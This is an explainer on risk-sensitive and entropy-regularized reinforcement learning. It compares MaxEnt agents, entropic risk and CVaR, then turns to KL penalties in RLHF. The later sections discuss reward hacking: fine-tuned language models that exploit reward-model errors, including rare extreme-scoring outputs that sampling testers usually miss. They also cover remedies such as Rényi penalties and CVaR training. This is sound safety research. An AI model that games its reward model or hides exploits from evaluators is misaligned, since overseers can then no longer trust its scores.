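| Policy and value penalties (Derman and colleagues) | Yes, within a chosen set | Yes, within a chosen set | No |
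| Entropic risk, θ > 0 | No | Yes, with a guarantee that weakens as the KL divergence grows | Yes, through the penalty for unfavorable returns |

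## Does an entropy bonus steer an agent away from bad outcomes?

An entropy bonus can steer an agent toward bad outcomes as easily as away from them. It rewards the agent for having many acceptable actions, regardless of how widely the results of those actions vary. In some environments the agent stays well away from danger, but often for reasons unrelated to risk. Researchers who want both caution and randomness have therefore built agents with an entropy term and a separate risk parameter.

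### A hundred risky buttons

Suppose a robot comes to a fork. The left branch has one button, which always gives a reward of 0. The right branch has 100 identical buttons, each of which gives a reward of −100 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise. The average reward on the right is −1, and the best possible reward there is 0, which the left button guarantees.

At α = 1, the right branch has a soft value of log(100e⁻¹) = 3.6 and the left branch has 0, so the MaxEnt agent goes right 97% of the time. Its CVaR over the worst 1% of episodes is −97, compared with 0 for an agent that always goes left. An entropic-risk agent with θ = 0.1 values the right branch at −10 log(0.99 + 0.01e¹⁰) = −54 and goes left.

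The MaxEnt agent goes right because the entropy bonus for choosing among identical buttons, log 100 ≈ 4.6, outweighs the average loss of 1. Risk-seeking does not explain this choice, since even a risk-seeking agent would go left because the right branch offers no chance of a gain.

Lowering the temperature solves the problem in this example, but adding more buttons would bring it back. The agent takes the two branches equally often at α = 0.22 and goes right only 0.5% of the time at α = 0.1. A KL penalty also helps if the reference policy takes each branch half the time and presses the right-hand buttons equally often. At α = 1 the agent then goes right 27% of the time, which is still often enough to give a CVaR of −27.

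The possible loss can be much larger without changing the MaxEnt agent's behavior. Suppose each right-hand button gives a reward of −10,000 with probability 1% and 100 otherwise. The average reward is still −1, so at α = 1 the agent still goes right 97% of the time, but its CVaR over the worst 1% of episodes falls to about −9,700.

Ashlag and colleagues proved a general version of this result in their Theorem 4.2. For any temperature, any fraction of worst episodes and any amount M, there is an environment where the policy that maximizes return plus an entropy bonus has a CVaR lower by M than the policy that maximizes ordinary expected return. The theorem covers both policy entropy and state entropy.

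The proof needs only two branches, one with a certain return and one leading to a gamble with a very slightly lower average return. The ordinary agent always takes the certain return, but the regularized agent takes each branch about half the time because the difference in averages is tiny compared with the temperature. We can then make the gamble's bad outcome as bad as we like and improve its good outcome to keep the average the same.

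The theorem shows that an entropy bonus cannot guarantee a good CVaR, but it does not show that the bonus usually makes CVaR worse. The ordinary agent in the proof also ignores risk, and it takes the safe branch only because that branch has a slightly higher average reward. If the right branch instead had one button that gave a reward of −10,000 with probability 1% and 102 otherwise, the average reward from pressing it would be about 1. The ordinary agent would always press it and have a CVaR of −10,000, while the MaxEnt agent at α = 1 would press it 73% of the time and have a CVaR of about −7,300. The bonus would improve CVaR in this case, even though the MaxEnt agent does not respond to the risk either.

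### Why a MaxEnt agent can look cautious

MaxEnt agents sometimes keep clear of cliffs and narrow passages, which looks like risk aversion. Suppose an agent has to get past a cliff and receives a reward of −1 for every step. The path along the edge takes 10 steps, and at each one the agent can either walk on or step off, which gives a reward of −100 and ends the episode. The inland path takes 14 steps, and at each one the agent has two equally good ways to walk on.

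At α = 1, the agent gets a bonus of 0.69 per step on the inland path for choosing randomly between two harmless actions, which gives the path a soft value of −4.3. On the edge path, the agent almost never steps off, so it gets almost no bonus and the soft value is −10. The agent goes inland 99.7% of the time.

The table shows what happens when the danger changes. The wind costs 100 on 1% of crossings, whatever the agent does.

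| Conditions | Plain expected return | MaxEnt, α = 1: chance of going inland | Entropic risk, θ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wind | Edge | 99.7% | Edge |
| No wind, and a handrail that makes it impossible to step off | Edge | 99.7% | Edge |
| Wind on the edge path | Edge | 99.9% | Inland |
| Wind on the inland path | Edge | 99.1% | Edge |

The handrail makes the edge safe, but the MaxEnt agent still avoids the edge because it has only one thing to do there. Moving the wind inland also hardly affects its choice. The risk-averse agent walks along the edge when there is no wind, because it can choose not to step off, and goes inland only when the wind makes the edge dangerous.

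The MaxEnt agent's detour can still be useful, because the inland path leaves more room for error if the robot turns out to be clumsier than it was in training. But avoiding a cliff doesn't mean the agent will avoid other dangers, such as the wind on the inland path.

### The narrow passage

Zhang and colleagues built a problem where the same preference leads the agent to choose a guaranteed loss. The agent first chooses between a passage and a dead end. In the passage, it picks a number between −1 and 1. The reward is 1 if the number falls in the middle tenth of that range (−0.1 to 0.1) and −20 otherwise. In the dead end, it also picks a number, but the reward is always −1.

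To succeed in the passage, the agent must concentrate its choices on a tenth of the range, which reduces its entropy by log 10 = 2.3 compared with choosing freely. At α = 1, this lowers the MaxEnt objective by 2.3, while getting 1 instead of −1 raises it by only 2. The dead end therefore scores 0.3 higher. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, the soft values are −0.603 for the passage and −0.304 for the dead end.

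The risk of missing the target barely affects the agent's choice. If it entered the passage, the ideal MaxEnt policy would miss only about once in 150 million attempts, and raising the penalty for a miss from 20 to 2,000 would change almost nothing. A risk-averse agent takes the passage for any positive θ because it can remove all risk by choosing a number in the target range every time.

That would change if the agent's aim were unreliable and one attempt in 100 missed no matter what it intended. The passage would still have an average reward of 0.79, but an agent with θ = 1 would value it at −15.4 and choose the certain loss.

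In the original problem, the ideal MaxEnt policy chooses the dead end 57% of the time, because the dead end's soft value is 0.3 higher. The soft actor-critic agent that Zhang and colleagues trained ended up there in almost every episode, partly because soft actor-critic draws its actions from a bell curve. To avoid the penalty of 20, the agent learned a curve much narrower than the target, which reduced its entropy and lowered the passage's soft value to about −1.70, compared with −0.49 for the dead end. They also trained an agent with *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a common method that limits how much the policy changes in each update. With no entropy bonus, that agent learned to take the passage.

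Lowering the temperature below 0.87 makes the passage more attractive than the dead end. However, Zhang and colleagues showed that a suitable dead-end reward can recreate the problem at any temperature. At α = 0.2, for example, the entropy penalty for the passage is 0.46, so a dead end with a reward of 0.6 is more attractive than a passage with a reward of 1.

### Adding traps to any environment

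Their *bifurcation theorem* extends the example to any decision problem with continuous actions. Suppose we pick a state and insert an intermediate state before each state that can follow it. In each intermediate state, one range of actions lets the agent continue as before, and another ends the episode with a fixed reward. By the theorem, we can choose the sizes of these ranges and the final rewards so that the MaxEnt policy at the original state matches any given distribution over actions, without changing the policy elsewhere. With suitable rewards for continuing, the policy that maximizes ordinary return also stays the same.

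This works because a wide range of poor actions can have a high soft value. If the two ranges have widths w₁ and w₂ and values Q₁ and Q₂, the intermediate state's soft value is

α log( w₁ exp(Q₁/α) + w₂ exp(Q₂/α) )

Widening the range of actions that ends the episode raises this value even when Q₂ is well below Q₁. An ordinary agent would take the better action regardless of the width.

Inserting such traps throughout an environment can reduce the MaxEnt policy's return to that of the worst policy in the original problem, while the best ordinary policy's return stays the same. More training would not help, because the theorem describes the policy that MaxEnt learning is supposed to converge to. Like the CVaR theorem, it shows only that such environments exist, and experiments are needed to determine whether real tasks resemble them.

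### Vehicles, quadrotors and quadrupeds

Zhang and colleagues compared soft actor-critic with PPO on six simulated control tasks, using five training runs for each. PPO did better on three tasks that required precise control: keeping a fast vehicle on a curved track, flying a quadrotor along a path by setting the speed of each rotor, and controlling the eight joints of a four-legged robot. Soft actor-critic always failed the quadrotor task when it had to control all four rotors, but learned it quickly when they fixed the thrust of two.

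They examined one moment when the vehicle was about to leave the track. The soft values were highest for driving farther away, because the agent expected to collect large entropy bonuses once it was off course. They also trained a second network on the same experience without the entropy bonuses. This network correctly gave the highest values to a small set of actions that braked and steered back toward the track. The agent therefore had enough experience to find the right action, but the bonuses obscured it.

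To test this explanation, they modified soft actor-critic to use the second network's values wherever the two networks disagreed strongly, and called this version AdaEnt. It keeps the bonus for randomness in the current action but can ignore the bonuses expected later. The table gives average scores (higher is better). Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot.

| Method | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
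|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic, α = 0.2 | −2,004 | −475 | 3,484 |
| Soft actor-critic, automatically tuned α | −1,552 | −667 | 2,572 |
| Soft actor-critic with AdaEnt | −1,250 | −248 | 3,285 |
| Soft Q-learning | −2,715 | −6,082 | 2,998 |
| Soft Q-learning with AdaEnt | −2,078 | −4,500 | 3,116 |

AdaEnt improved both algorithms on the vehicle and quadrotor tasks, which supports the explanation. The quadrotor result for soft actor-critic is fairly clear, since the standard deviation fell from 245 to 45 as the average improved. The vehicle result is less certain because the standard deviations were 868 and 725, about as large as the improvement. Automatic tuning, which applies one temperature to every state, helped with the vehicle but not the quadrotor, and still did not beat PPO. Zhang and colleagues do not recommend AdaEnt as a practical algorithm because reliably comparing the two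 sets of values becomes unrealistic with many action dimensions.

Soft actor-critic did better than PPO on the other three tasks. In one, the agent had to get around a wall to reach its goal. PPO learned to move toward the goal and stopped in front of the wall, while soft actor-critic tried a wider range of actions and found a way past. Soft actor-critic was also better at swinging up and balancing a two-link arm. On Hopper, the entropy bonuses led the agent to lean forward at a stage of training when a more stable pose would have earned more reward, and it later learned a better way to hop.

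These experiments show that the problem in the narrow passage can occur in realistic control tasks, and that the same bonuses can help an agent escape a mediocre solution. They measured average returns rather than CVaR, so they are not direct evidence about rare disasters.

### Changing the risk parameter in an agent with both terms

If an agent has both an entropy term and a risk parameter, researchers can keep the entropy term fixed and change the risk parameter to see what risk sensitivity adds. *Risk-Sensitive Variational Actor-Critic* (Granados, Ebrahimi and Pacheco, 2025) uses an algorithm that has both. The algorithm learns a model of the environment and a distorted copy of that model, then trains the agent on simulated experience from the copy. The copy is a learned version of the imaginary ally or adversary in the Gibbs identity.

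The entropy term in their policy objective has a weight of one, whatever the value of θ. Their value estimates leave out later entropy bonuses, so the agent has no incentive to seek out states with many options, such as the branch with 100 buttons.

A choice among three actions shows the effect of θ, the entropic-risk parameter. The first action always gives a reward of 1, the second gives 4 or 0 with equal probability, and the third gives 10 with probability 10% and otherwise 0. An ordinary agent takes the second action, which has the highest average reward. An entropic-risk agent takes the first at θ = 1 and the third at θ = −1. A MaxEnt agent with α = 1 would take the second action 58% of the time and each of the others 21% of the time. It treats the first and third actions alike because both have an average reward of 1.

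A grid with a cliff shows the difference between risk aversion and the apparent caution described earlier. Moves sometimes go in a random direction, so an agent near the cliff can fall off. Over 1,000 episodes, the agent with θ = −1 took the shortest route and occasionally fell. The agent with θ = 2 took a longer route that avoided the cliff area. An ordinary agent took a route between the two and rarely fell.

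In a second test, the agent started in the middle of a square and moved with random errors. Leaving through the bottom edge paid more the closer the agent was to a corner, up to 100, but leaving through either side cost 100. The agents with different risk parameters left in different places:

| Risk parameter θ | Where the agent usually left the square |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Near the middle of the bottom edge |
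| −0.01, almost risk-neutral | Between the middle and the corners, and less often near the corners |
| −0.5 | Near the corners |

Granados and colleagues then added random rewards to part of the track in three simulated robot tasks. These had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10, so adding them was similar to widening a gamble while keeping its average fixed. An entropy bonus gives an agent no reason to avoid such noise, whereas under entropic risk each noisy step lowers the value by 50θ.

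They built one version of their algorithm on soft actor-critic and another on TD3, which has no entropy bonus. In the risk-averse setting, their algorithm learned to respond to the noise and earned higher returns than three other risk-averse methods. Changing the risk parameter also produced risk-seeking policies. Because the noise did not affect the average reward, this is good evidence that the risk term caused the change in behavior.

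Ito and Kashima also kept the entropy weight fixed, at 0.1, in their pendulum experiment. Changing θ made no significant difference on the original pendulum. On longer pendulums, the more risk-seeking agents were less robust, but probably because of imperfect training rather than different attitudes to risk.

### When entropy did better under changed conditions

In *Risk-Sensitive Soft Actor-Critic for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning under Distribution Shifts*, training with an entropy bonus made an agent slightly more robust to changed conditions than training with a risk term did. The agent collected items on a 5-by-5 grid and delivered them to a fixed location. Each move reduced its reward by 1 and each delivery added 15. Items appeared at random and vanished after ten time steps. The agent was trained on one pattern of item locations and then tested on eleven others.

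Each agent's score is its improvement over a simple greedy rule, as a percentage of the improvement achieved by an agent trained on the new pattern. Ordinary soft actor-critic scored 20%. The best risk-averse agent, at θ = 2, scored 53%, and an agent with only an entropy bonus scored 60%. Agents trained on partly randomized item locations scored about 60–80% when at least 40% of the locations were random.

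The ordinary and risk-averse agents had an entropy bonus for only the first 800,000 of the 2 million training steps, while the entropy-only agent kept it until the end. Keeping the bonus made the agent more robust to new patterns but reduced its performance on the original one, whereas moderate risk aversion improved both. The risk-averse agent did better overall if performance on the original pattern counted for at least 37% of the score. Combining the entropy bonus with risk aversion gave no further improvement.

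With the entropy schedule unchanged, raising θ to 2 improved performance on the new patterns. At higher values, performance declined, became less stable and eventually collapsed. A shortcut in the algorithm makes it doubtful that these changes are a direct effect of risk aversion, although they look like one.

Entropic risk requires averaging exponentials over the possible next states, but the algorithm uses only one observed next state at a time. The logarithm of the exponential of a single number is that number, so training combines the results in much the same way as an ordinary average. The risk parameter therefore affects how the algorithm treats differences between the agent's own next actions, but not how it treats randomness in the environment.

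If the agent has no further choices, this algorithm learns a value of 1 at any θ for the earlier gamble, which pays 3 or −1 with equal probability. The same problem arises in longer tasks if the agent always takes the same action in each state, which is roughly what one would expect once the entropy bonus is gone. The measured improvements are still useful, but they probably come from how θ affects training. The researchers suggest that reducing variance helps the agent find a better policy.

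They knew the shortcut gave a biased estimate, but used it because a more faithful version, which learned the exponentials directly, was unstable. With that version, the agent learned never to move for every risk-averse setting they tried. Ito and Kashima's algorithm does average the exponentials over next states, but it is also unstable unless θ is close to zero.

The learned model in the 2025 algorithm avoids this problem by distorting the probabilities instead of learning exponential values. Granados and Pacheco later developed a method that needs no model of the environment and optimizes entropic risk without explicitly representing the exponential values or their gradients. They report that it trains more stably than earlier methods and reliably learns risk-sensitive policies on simulated robot tasks with added risk.

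## Does the KL penalty in fine-tuning guard against rare bad outputs?

The KL penalty protects only weakly against rare bad outputs. It limits how far a fine-tuned model departs from the reference model on average, and a rare output can become much more common without changing that average much. Developers who want fewer terrible outcomes have to make the objective itself penalize risk, which several research groups have tried.

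### A reweighted reference model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to make language models more helpful and less harmful. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes its three stages. First, developers train a model to imitate good responses. Second, people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a *reward model* to give the preferred ones higher scores. Third, developers use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a KL penalty for departing from the *reference model*, the model produced by the first stage.

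For a prompt x and a response y with score r(x,y), the third stage maximizes

E_π[r(x,y)] − α KL(π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x))

By the Gibbs identity, with responses as the alternatives, the best policy and its value are

π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/α) / Z(x)

α log Z(x) = α log E_π₀[exp(r(x,y)/α)]

At α = 1, if one response scores 2.3 points more than another, its probability relative to the other increases tenfold. The model can apply this reweighting exactly because adding a token (a word or part of a word) to a text has only one possible result.

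The value α log Z is also the certainty equivalent, for a risk-seeking agent with θ = −1/α, of the reward from a response drawn at random from the reference model. But the tuned model chooses the response rather than facing that random draw, so the formula doesn't show how it treats uncertainty about what happens after the response.

For example, if a reward model scores medical advice by its average benefit, advice that helps some users and harms others can score the same as safe advice. As with the earlier gamble, tuning then leaves the relative probability of the two unchanged. If the human raters dislike risky advice, it will score lower and the tuned model will give it less often, but this caution comes from the raters, not the KL penalty.

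### A one-in-a-thousand exploit

Suppose one in 1,000 responses from the reference model is an exploit, a worthless response that the reward model scores highly. The reward model gives the exploit a score of 10 and every other response a score of 0.

| α | Probability of the exploit | Mean score | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.7% | 9.57 | 6.43 |
| 2 | 12.9% | 1.29 | 0.51 |
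| 5 | 0.7% | 0.07 | 0.008 |

At α = 1, producing the exploit almost every time adds 9.57 to the mean score and incurs a penalty of only 6.43. As α rises, the probability of the exploit falls, reaching 50% at α = 1.45. Even at α = 5, the exploit is seven times as common as in the reference model.

These probabilities would be the same even if the exploit were disastrous for the user, unless its score reflected the harm. The theorems on robustness to reward errors don't cover this case because their robust set excludes an overestimate of one reward when all the others are right.

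### What a limit on KL guarantees

Developers often adjust α during training to keep the KL divergence near a target. Suppose it is at most D for a given prompt. Let q be the probability of some bad output under the reference model and p its probability under the tuned model. Treating all other outputs as a single group cannot increase the divergence, so

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ D

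The sum p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) is never below −log 2, and −(1 − p) log(1 − q) is never negative. Therefore

p ≤ (D + log 2) / log(1/q)

For an output with a reference probability of one in a million and D = 6.4, about the divergence in the first row of the table, the limit is 7.09/13.82, or 51%. A policy can reach about this limit within the budget by making this one output more likely and keeping the others in their original proportions.

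The limit is weak because it depends on the logarithm of q. If the output were a thousand times rarer, at one in a billion, the limit would only fall to 34%. Keeping the one-in-a-million output below 1% would require a D of about 0.08, which is so small that fine-tuning could not raise the share of polite responses from 50% to much more than 70%.

D is the divergence for the whole response, which is the sum of the divergences at each token. In a response of 500 tokens, a total of 6.4 averages only 0.013 per token, and that average can make the tuned model seem closer to the reference than it is.

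### Heavy-tailed reward errors

The exploit in the example scored 10, but a worse reward model might give a few outputs enormous scores. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies this case. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The paper models the score as the response's true quality plus an error, and examines what happens when the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that its chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

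They proved that if the reference model's scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high mean score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. To construct such a policy, they pick a very high score t and raise the probability of exceeding it to c/t, which adds about c or more to the mean. The following table uses c = 10.

| Score to exceed, t | New probability | KL divergence if the original chance was t⁻³ (heavy tail) | KL divergence if it was e⁻ᵗ (light tail) |
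|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

Aiming for a higher score lowers the KL penalty for the same gain when the tail is heavy, but not when it is light. Under a heavy tail, the average of exp(r/α) is infinite for every α, so the formula for the best policy does not give a valid policy, however large the penalty.

If only the error is heavy-tailed, these policies can have a huge mean score and a true quality no better than the reference model's. They are also hard to detect. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an online post about the same result, points out that such a policy matches the reference almost all the time and only rarely produces an output with an extreme score. For the policy in the second row of the table, a tester who sampled 10,000 responses would have a 90% chance of seeing nothing unusual.

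The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think training with a fixed penalty would more likely increase both the score and the divergence, which could still improve true quality. They are more pessimistic about training with a fixed KL target. Once the mean score is large, more extreme exploits can raise it further at the same KL divergence, and keeping the other responses good adds little to it.

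They also proved that if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then true quality grows without limit as α shrinks. Independence is a strong assumption, though. In one of their examples, quality follows a bell curve and the reward model makes errors only on responses of middling quality. Selecting for very high scores then yields responses of average quality, because the highest scores come from errors.

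"Catastrophic Goodhart" tested whether two open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, have heavy-tailed scores. Both models scored 30,000 random token sequences, and the larger one also scored 16,000 responses from a chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, except that the result for the larger model on random text was ambiguous. The paper also reports a search for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best sequence found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would give a KL divergence of 13.35, while raising the mean score by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it could not rule out extreme scores elsewhere.

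Practitioners do see over-optimization with such models, meaning that the score rises as quality falls, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and quality are not independent.

### Rényi penalties

One remedy is to replace KL with a divergence that grows faster when a rare output becomes common, such as the Rényi divergence of order above 1. The table shows the highest probability an output can reach when each divergence is at most 6.4.

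| Divergence limited to 6.4 | Output with reference probability 1 in 1,000 | Output with reference probability 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| KL (order 1) | 95% | 51% |
| Rényi, order 2 | 78% | 2.5% |
| Rényi, order 4 | 68% | 0.4% |
| Rényi, infinite order | 60% | 0.06% |

The last row is equivalent to capping every output at about 600 times its original probability. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* suggests a cap of this kind for heavy-tailed errors. *Best-of-n* sampling with n = 600, which draws 600 responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest score, also satisfies the cap. Rényi limits are far better than KL for extremely rare outputs, but the one-in-a-thousand exploit can still become common. The comparison also somewhat overstates the advantage of Rényi limits. A Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence, so the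 same numerical limit also restricts useful changes more.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the best policy under a limit on Rényi divergence. At order 2, this policy weights each response by its reference probability times the amount by which its score exceeds a threshold, and gives responses below the threshold zero probability. Above the threshold, an extra point of score adds a fixed amount to a response's weight, whereas under KL it multiplies the weight by a fixed factor.

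They proved that limiting the Rényi divergence bounds the gain in mean score for a family of heavy-tailed distributions. The family doesn't include power laws such as t⁻³, but a standard inequality covers that case using the divergence of order 2. If the reference model's scores have a standard deviation of σ and this divergence is at most D, the mean score can rise by at most σ√(e^D − 1). These results rule out unbounded gains in the mean score, but they don't show that true quality improves.

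In their main experiment, they fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters using a small reward model, and measured quality with a stronger reward model not used in training. Because the small model's scores were roughly light-tailed, they made the tails heavier by raising the size of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign. With a KL penalty, measured quality rose and then collapsed as the divergence grew. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it usually rose and leveled off.

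A second experiment used heavy tails that came from weaknesses in the reward model. The policy searched for token sequences that the reward model scored highly, even if they were nonsense. Quality, as scored by a separate reward model, again rose and then fell under the KL penalty, but it leveled off under Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4. Both experiments gave every penalty the same weight, which makes a Rényi penalty stronger than a KL one, so the tighter constraint may explain part of the stability. No people judged the responses.

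### What the KL penalty is good for

Without a penalty, the best policy would give all its probability to the highest-scoring response to each prompt. Raheja and Pochhi describe how this removes variety and ignores the preferences of minorities among the raters. The KL penalty keeps some probability on other good responses.

The KL penalty also limits over-optimization. Kwa and colleagues cite experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which true performance began to fall once the divergence from the reference model grew too large. Reward models are most reliable on text similar to their training data, so staying near the reference model keeps the scores more meaningful. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) point out in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* that a large departure may also damage abilities the scores don't capture.

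The penalty is especially effective against gibberish. The high-scoring token sequence that Kwa and colleagues found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the chat model. At α = 1, it would need to score about 1,340 points more than ordinary responses to become common, but it scored only 2.2. The penalty is much less useful against faults the reference model already has some tendency toward, such as flattery or padding.

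A limited score range gives a firmer guarantee. When the highest and lowest possible scores differ by B, the best policy makes no output more than exp(B/α) times as likely as it was before fine-tuning. With B = 10, this factor is 22,026 at α = 1 but only 7.4 at α = 5. A developer can therefore limit how much fine-tuning amplifies rare outputs by clipping the scores and keeping α high, although the guarantee no longer holds if an automatic controller lowers α to reach a KL target. Clipping also has a drawback when extreme values are real. For example, Kwa and colleagues note that a stock-trading agent would have no incentive to avoid huge losses if its rewards had a floor.

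### Training on the worst episodes

A more direct approach is to change what the training maximizes. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) used CVaR instead of the average return. Their method generates batches of responses and scores them. It first updates the model using whole batches, so that the model can learn from successes, then gradually drops the highest-scoring responses until only a chosen fraction with the lowest scores remains. It keeps the KL penalty throughout.

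One task was to complete movie reviews in a positive tone using GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Average sentiment on the most negative prompts, where higher is better, was −2.47 before reinforcement learning, −1.16 after ordinary RLHF, and −0.44 after the CVaR method. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a sample of good text is under the model, was 44.3 with ordinary RLHF and 47.4 with the CVaR method, a small loss of fluency. The figures for ordinary RLHF and the CVaR method are averages over three training runs each, with standard deviations in sentiment of 0.37 and 0.51 respectively, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The CVaR method also reduced toxicity on two other sets of prompts.

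These results are mainly about hard prompts. A model can improve on those without becoming less likely to give a one-in-a-million terrible answer to an ordinary question. The method also did better than ordinary RLHF across all prompts, which suggests that concentrating on difficult cases was a good way to train in general.

In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained one model that lets the user choose the fraction. A small extra network, which adds about 1% to the model's size, adjusts some of the model's parameters according to the chosen fraction. Another network learns a threshold for each prompt and fraction, so that training can give extra weight to responses that score below it. The researchers trained the model on fractions of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, then tested it on fractions in between. The table gives results for a 70-million-parameter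 model on a harmlessness task.

| Model | Average score, worst 20% of responses | Average score, worst 80% of responses |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| CVaR training for the worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| CVaR training for the worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| CVaR training for the fraction tested | 8.58 | 9.21 |
| One adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 |

The adjustable model almost matched separate models trained for each fraction. But the model trained for the worst 10% did nearly as well at every fraction, so adjusting the fraction helped little on this task. The trade-off was larger on the movie-review task.

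In theory, the choice of fraction shouldn't matter. Liu and colleagues apply CVaR to the score after subtracting the KL term, r − α log(π/π₀). Under the ordinary KL-regularized optimum, this quantity is the same for every response to a prompt, just as a MaxEnt agent's total is constant in a deterministic environment. The average over the worst fraction of responses therefore equals the overall average, and since no other policy has a higher overall average, the ordinary optimum is the best policy for every fraction. The measured differences must come from imperfect training, as they probably did in the pendulum experiment. CVaR training can still be useful if it moves the remaining errors away from the worst responses.

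### Weighting the whole distribution of harm

*Safe RLHF* uses a second learned model to score the harmfulness of responses, called their cost, and limits the average cost. Since very safe responses can then offset a few harmful ones, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare whole cost distributions instead. Their method sorts the costs of the tuned and reference models from lowest to highest and measures the improvement at each rank. Giving more weight to the highest-cost ranks makes training more risk-averse. Such weights define *spectral risk measures*, a family that includes the average and CVaR. The method keeps the KL penalty in the objective.

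They trained a 3-billion-parameter model and measured the share of responses that the cost model rated safe. They also used HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, and had GPT-4o-mini judge which of two responses was less harmful.

| Training | Safe responses | HarmBench against Safe RLHF: won, tied, lost |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 55% | 12%, 20%, 68% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – |
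| Equal weights | 92% | 38%, 22%, 40% |
| CVaR weights | 97% | 29%, 47%, 25% |
| Exponentially rising weights | 96% | 28%, 52%, 20% |

Weighting the worst ranks helped only slightly, and the difference on HarmBench between CVaR weights and Safe RLHF is within the variation between training runs. The CVaR version also had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF and was less helpful according to the reward model, which is a reasonable trade if severe harm matters most.

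The constraint requires the improvements to add up to at least a set minimum but doesn't subtract the declines at ranks where the tuned model is worse, so large improvements at some ranks could satisfy it despite declines at others. The guarantee of lower risk holds only if those declines are small enough, which Chittepu and colleagues say is typically the case by the end of training.

### Uncertainty about the scores

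CVaR and spectral weights still depend on accurate scores. An exploit with a score of 10 would look like one of the best responses, so training on the worst ones would not make it less likely. Banerjee and colleagues address errors in the scores. They trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and found that the models often disagreed. On a scale from 1 to 20, the standard deviation of the scores for a single response was typically about 2. The models agreed more about which of two responses was better, especially on reasoning questions.

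They define risk as the chance that the tuned policy earns less true reward than the reference. In a simulation with three possible responses, the worst response had the least certain score. A policy that ignored uncertainty did worse than the reference in 39% of 1,000 trials, while one that allowed for it did so in 0.15%. They also proved that, for small updates and normally distributed errors, the safest penalty gives more weight to changes that depend on uncertain scores. A KL penalty has the same form for small updates, but its weights depend only on the reference probabilities.

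In the exploit example, suppose ten reward models give the exploit an average score of 10 with a standard deviation of 4, and agree on everything else. Subtracting two standard deviations lowers the exploit's score to 2. At α = 1, the tuned model then produces the exploit 0.7% of the time instead of 95.7%. If all ten models made the same mistake, however, the standard deviation would be zero and the subtraction would not lower the exploit's score.

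### Seeking risk to solve harder problems

Risk seeking can be useful when the scores are reliable. In mathematics, for example, a program can check the final answer, and one correct solution among many attempts is valuable. But reinforcement learning often makes a model repeat the methods it already prefers. To counter this, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models to maximize −(1/θ) log E_π[exp(−θr)] with a negative θ in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*. The formula resembles the value of the KL-regularized optimum, but the average is over responses from the model being trained instead of the fixed reference model.

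The change gives rare successes more influence. Suppose a model gets 1 attempt in 16 right, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Ordinary training gives the correct attempt a weight of 0.94 in the update, and setting θ = −2 raises this to 2.14. If the model instead gets 15 of the 16 attempts right, the same setting reduces the penalty for the one wrong attempt from 0.94 to 0.43.

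The table compares this method with GRPO, a common algorithm that maximizes average reward, on six sets of mathematics problems. It gives the average percentage of problems solved in one attempt and in at least one of 32 attempts.

| Model | GRPO: 1 attempt | Risk-seeking: 1 attempt | GRPO: 32 attempts | Risk-seeking: 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 21.4 | 21.3 | 37.5 | 42.0 |
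| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 26.6 | 28.6 | 45.3 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.7 | 30.3 | 48.1 | 53.1 |

If each response has a fixed reward, always giving the best response is optimal for any value of the risk parameter θ, so risk seeking affects how the model learns but not which policy is ideal. A risk-seeking learner is less likely to settle on a mediocre response before it finds a better one. Risk seeking is dangerous with a faulty reward model, because training would also amplify rare responses that exploit its errors.

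### Acting through tools

The argument so far assumes that nothing random happens after the model finishes writing. Kwa and colleagues' theorem for language models, for instance, assumes that each token leads to one known next state. This assumption can fail when a model runs commands, browses websites or sends messages, because the same action can have different results. A policy can make its own extreme outputs more likely, but it can't change the chance that a given action has an extreme result.

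Suppose an agent can either leave a database alone, for a reward of 0, or run an update that gives 2 with probability 99% and −100 otherwise. The update's mean reward is 0.98. If the reference model chooses each option half the time, a KL-regularized agent with α = 1 runs the update 73% of the time. A risk-averse agent with θ = 0.1 values the update at −54 and leaves the database alone.

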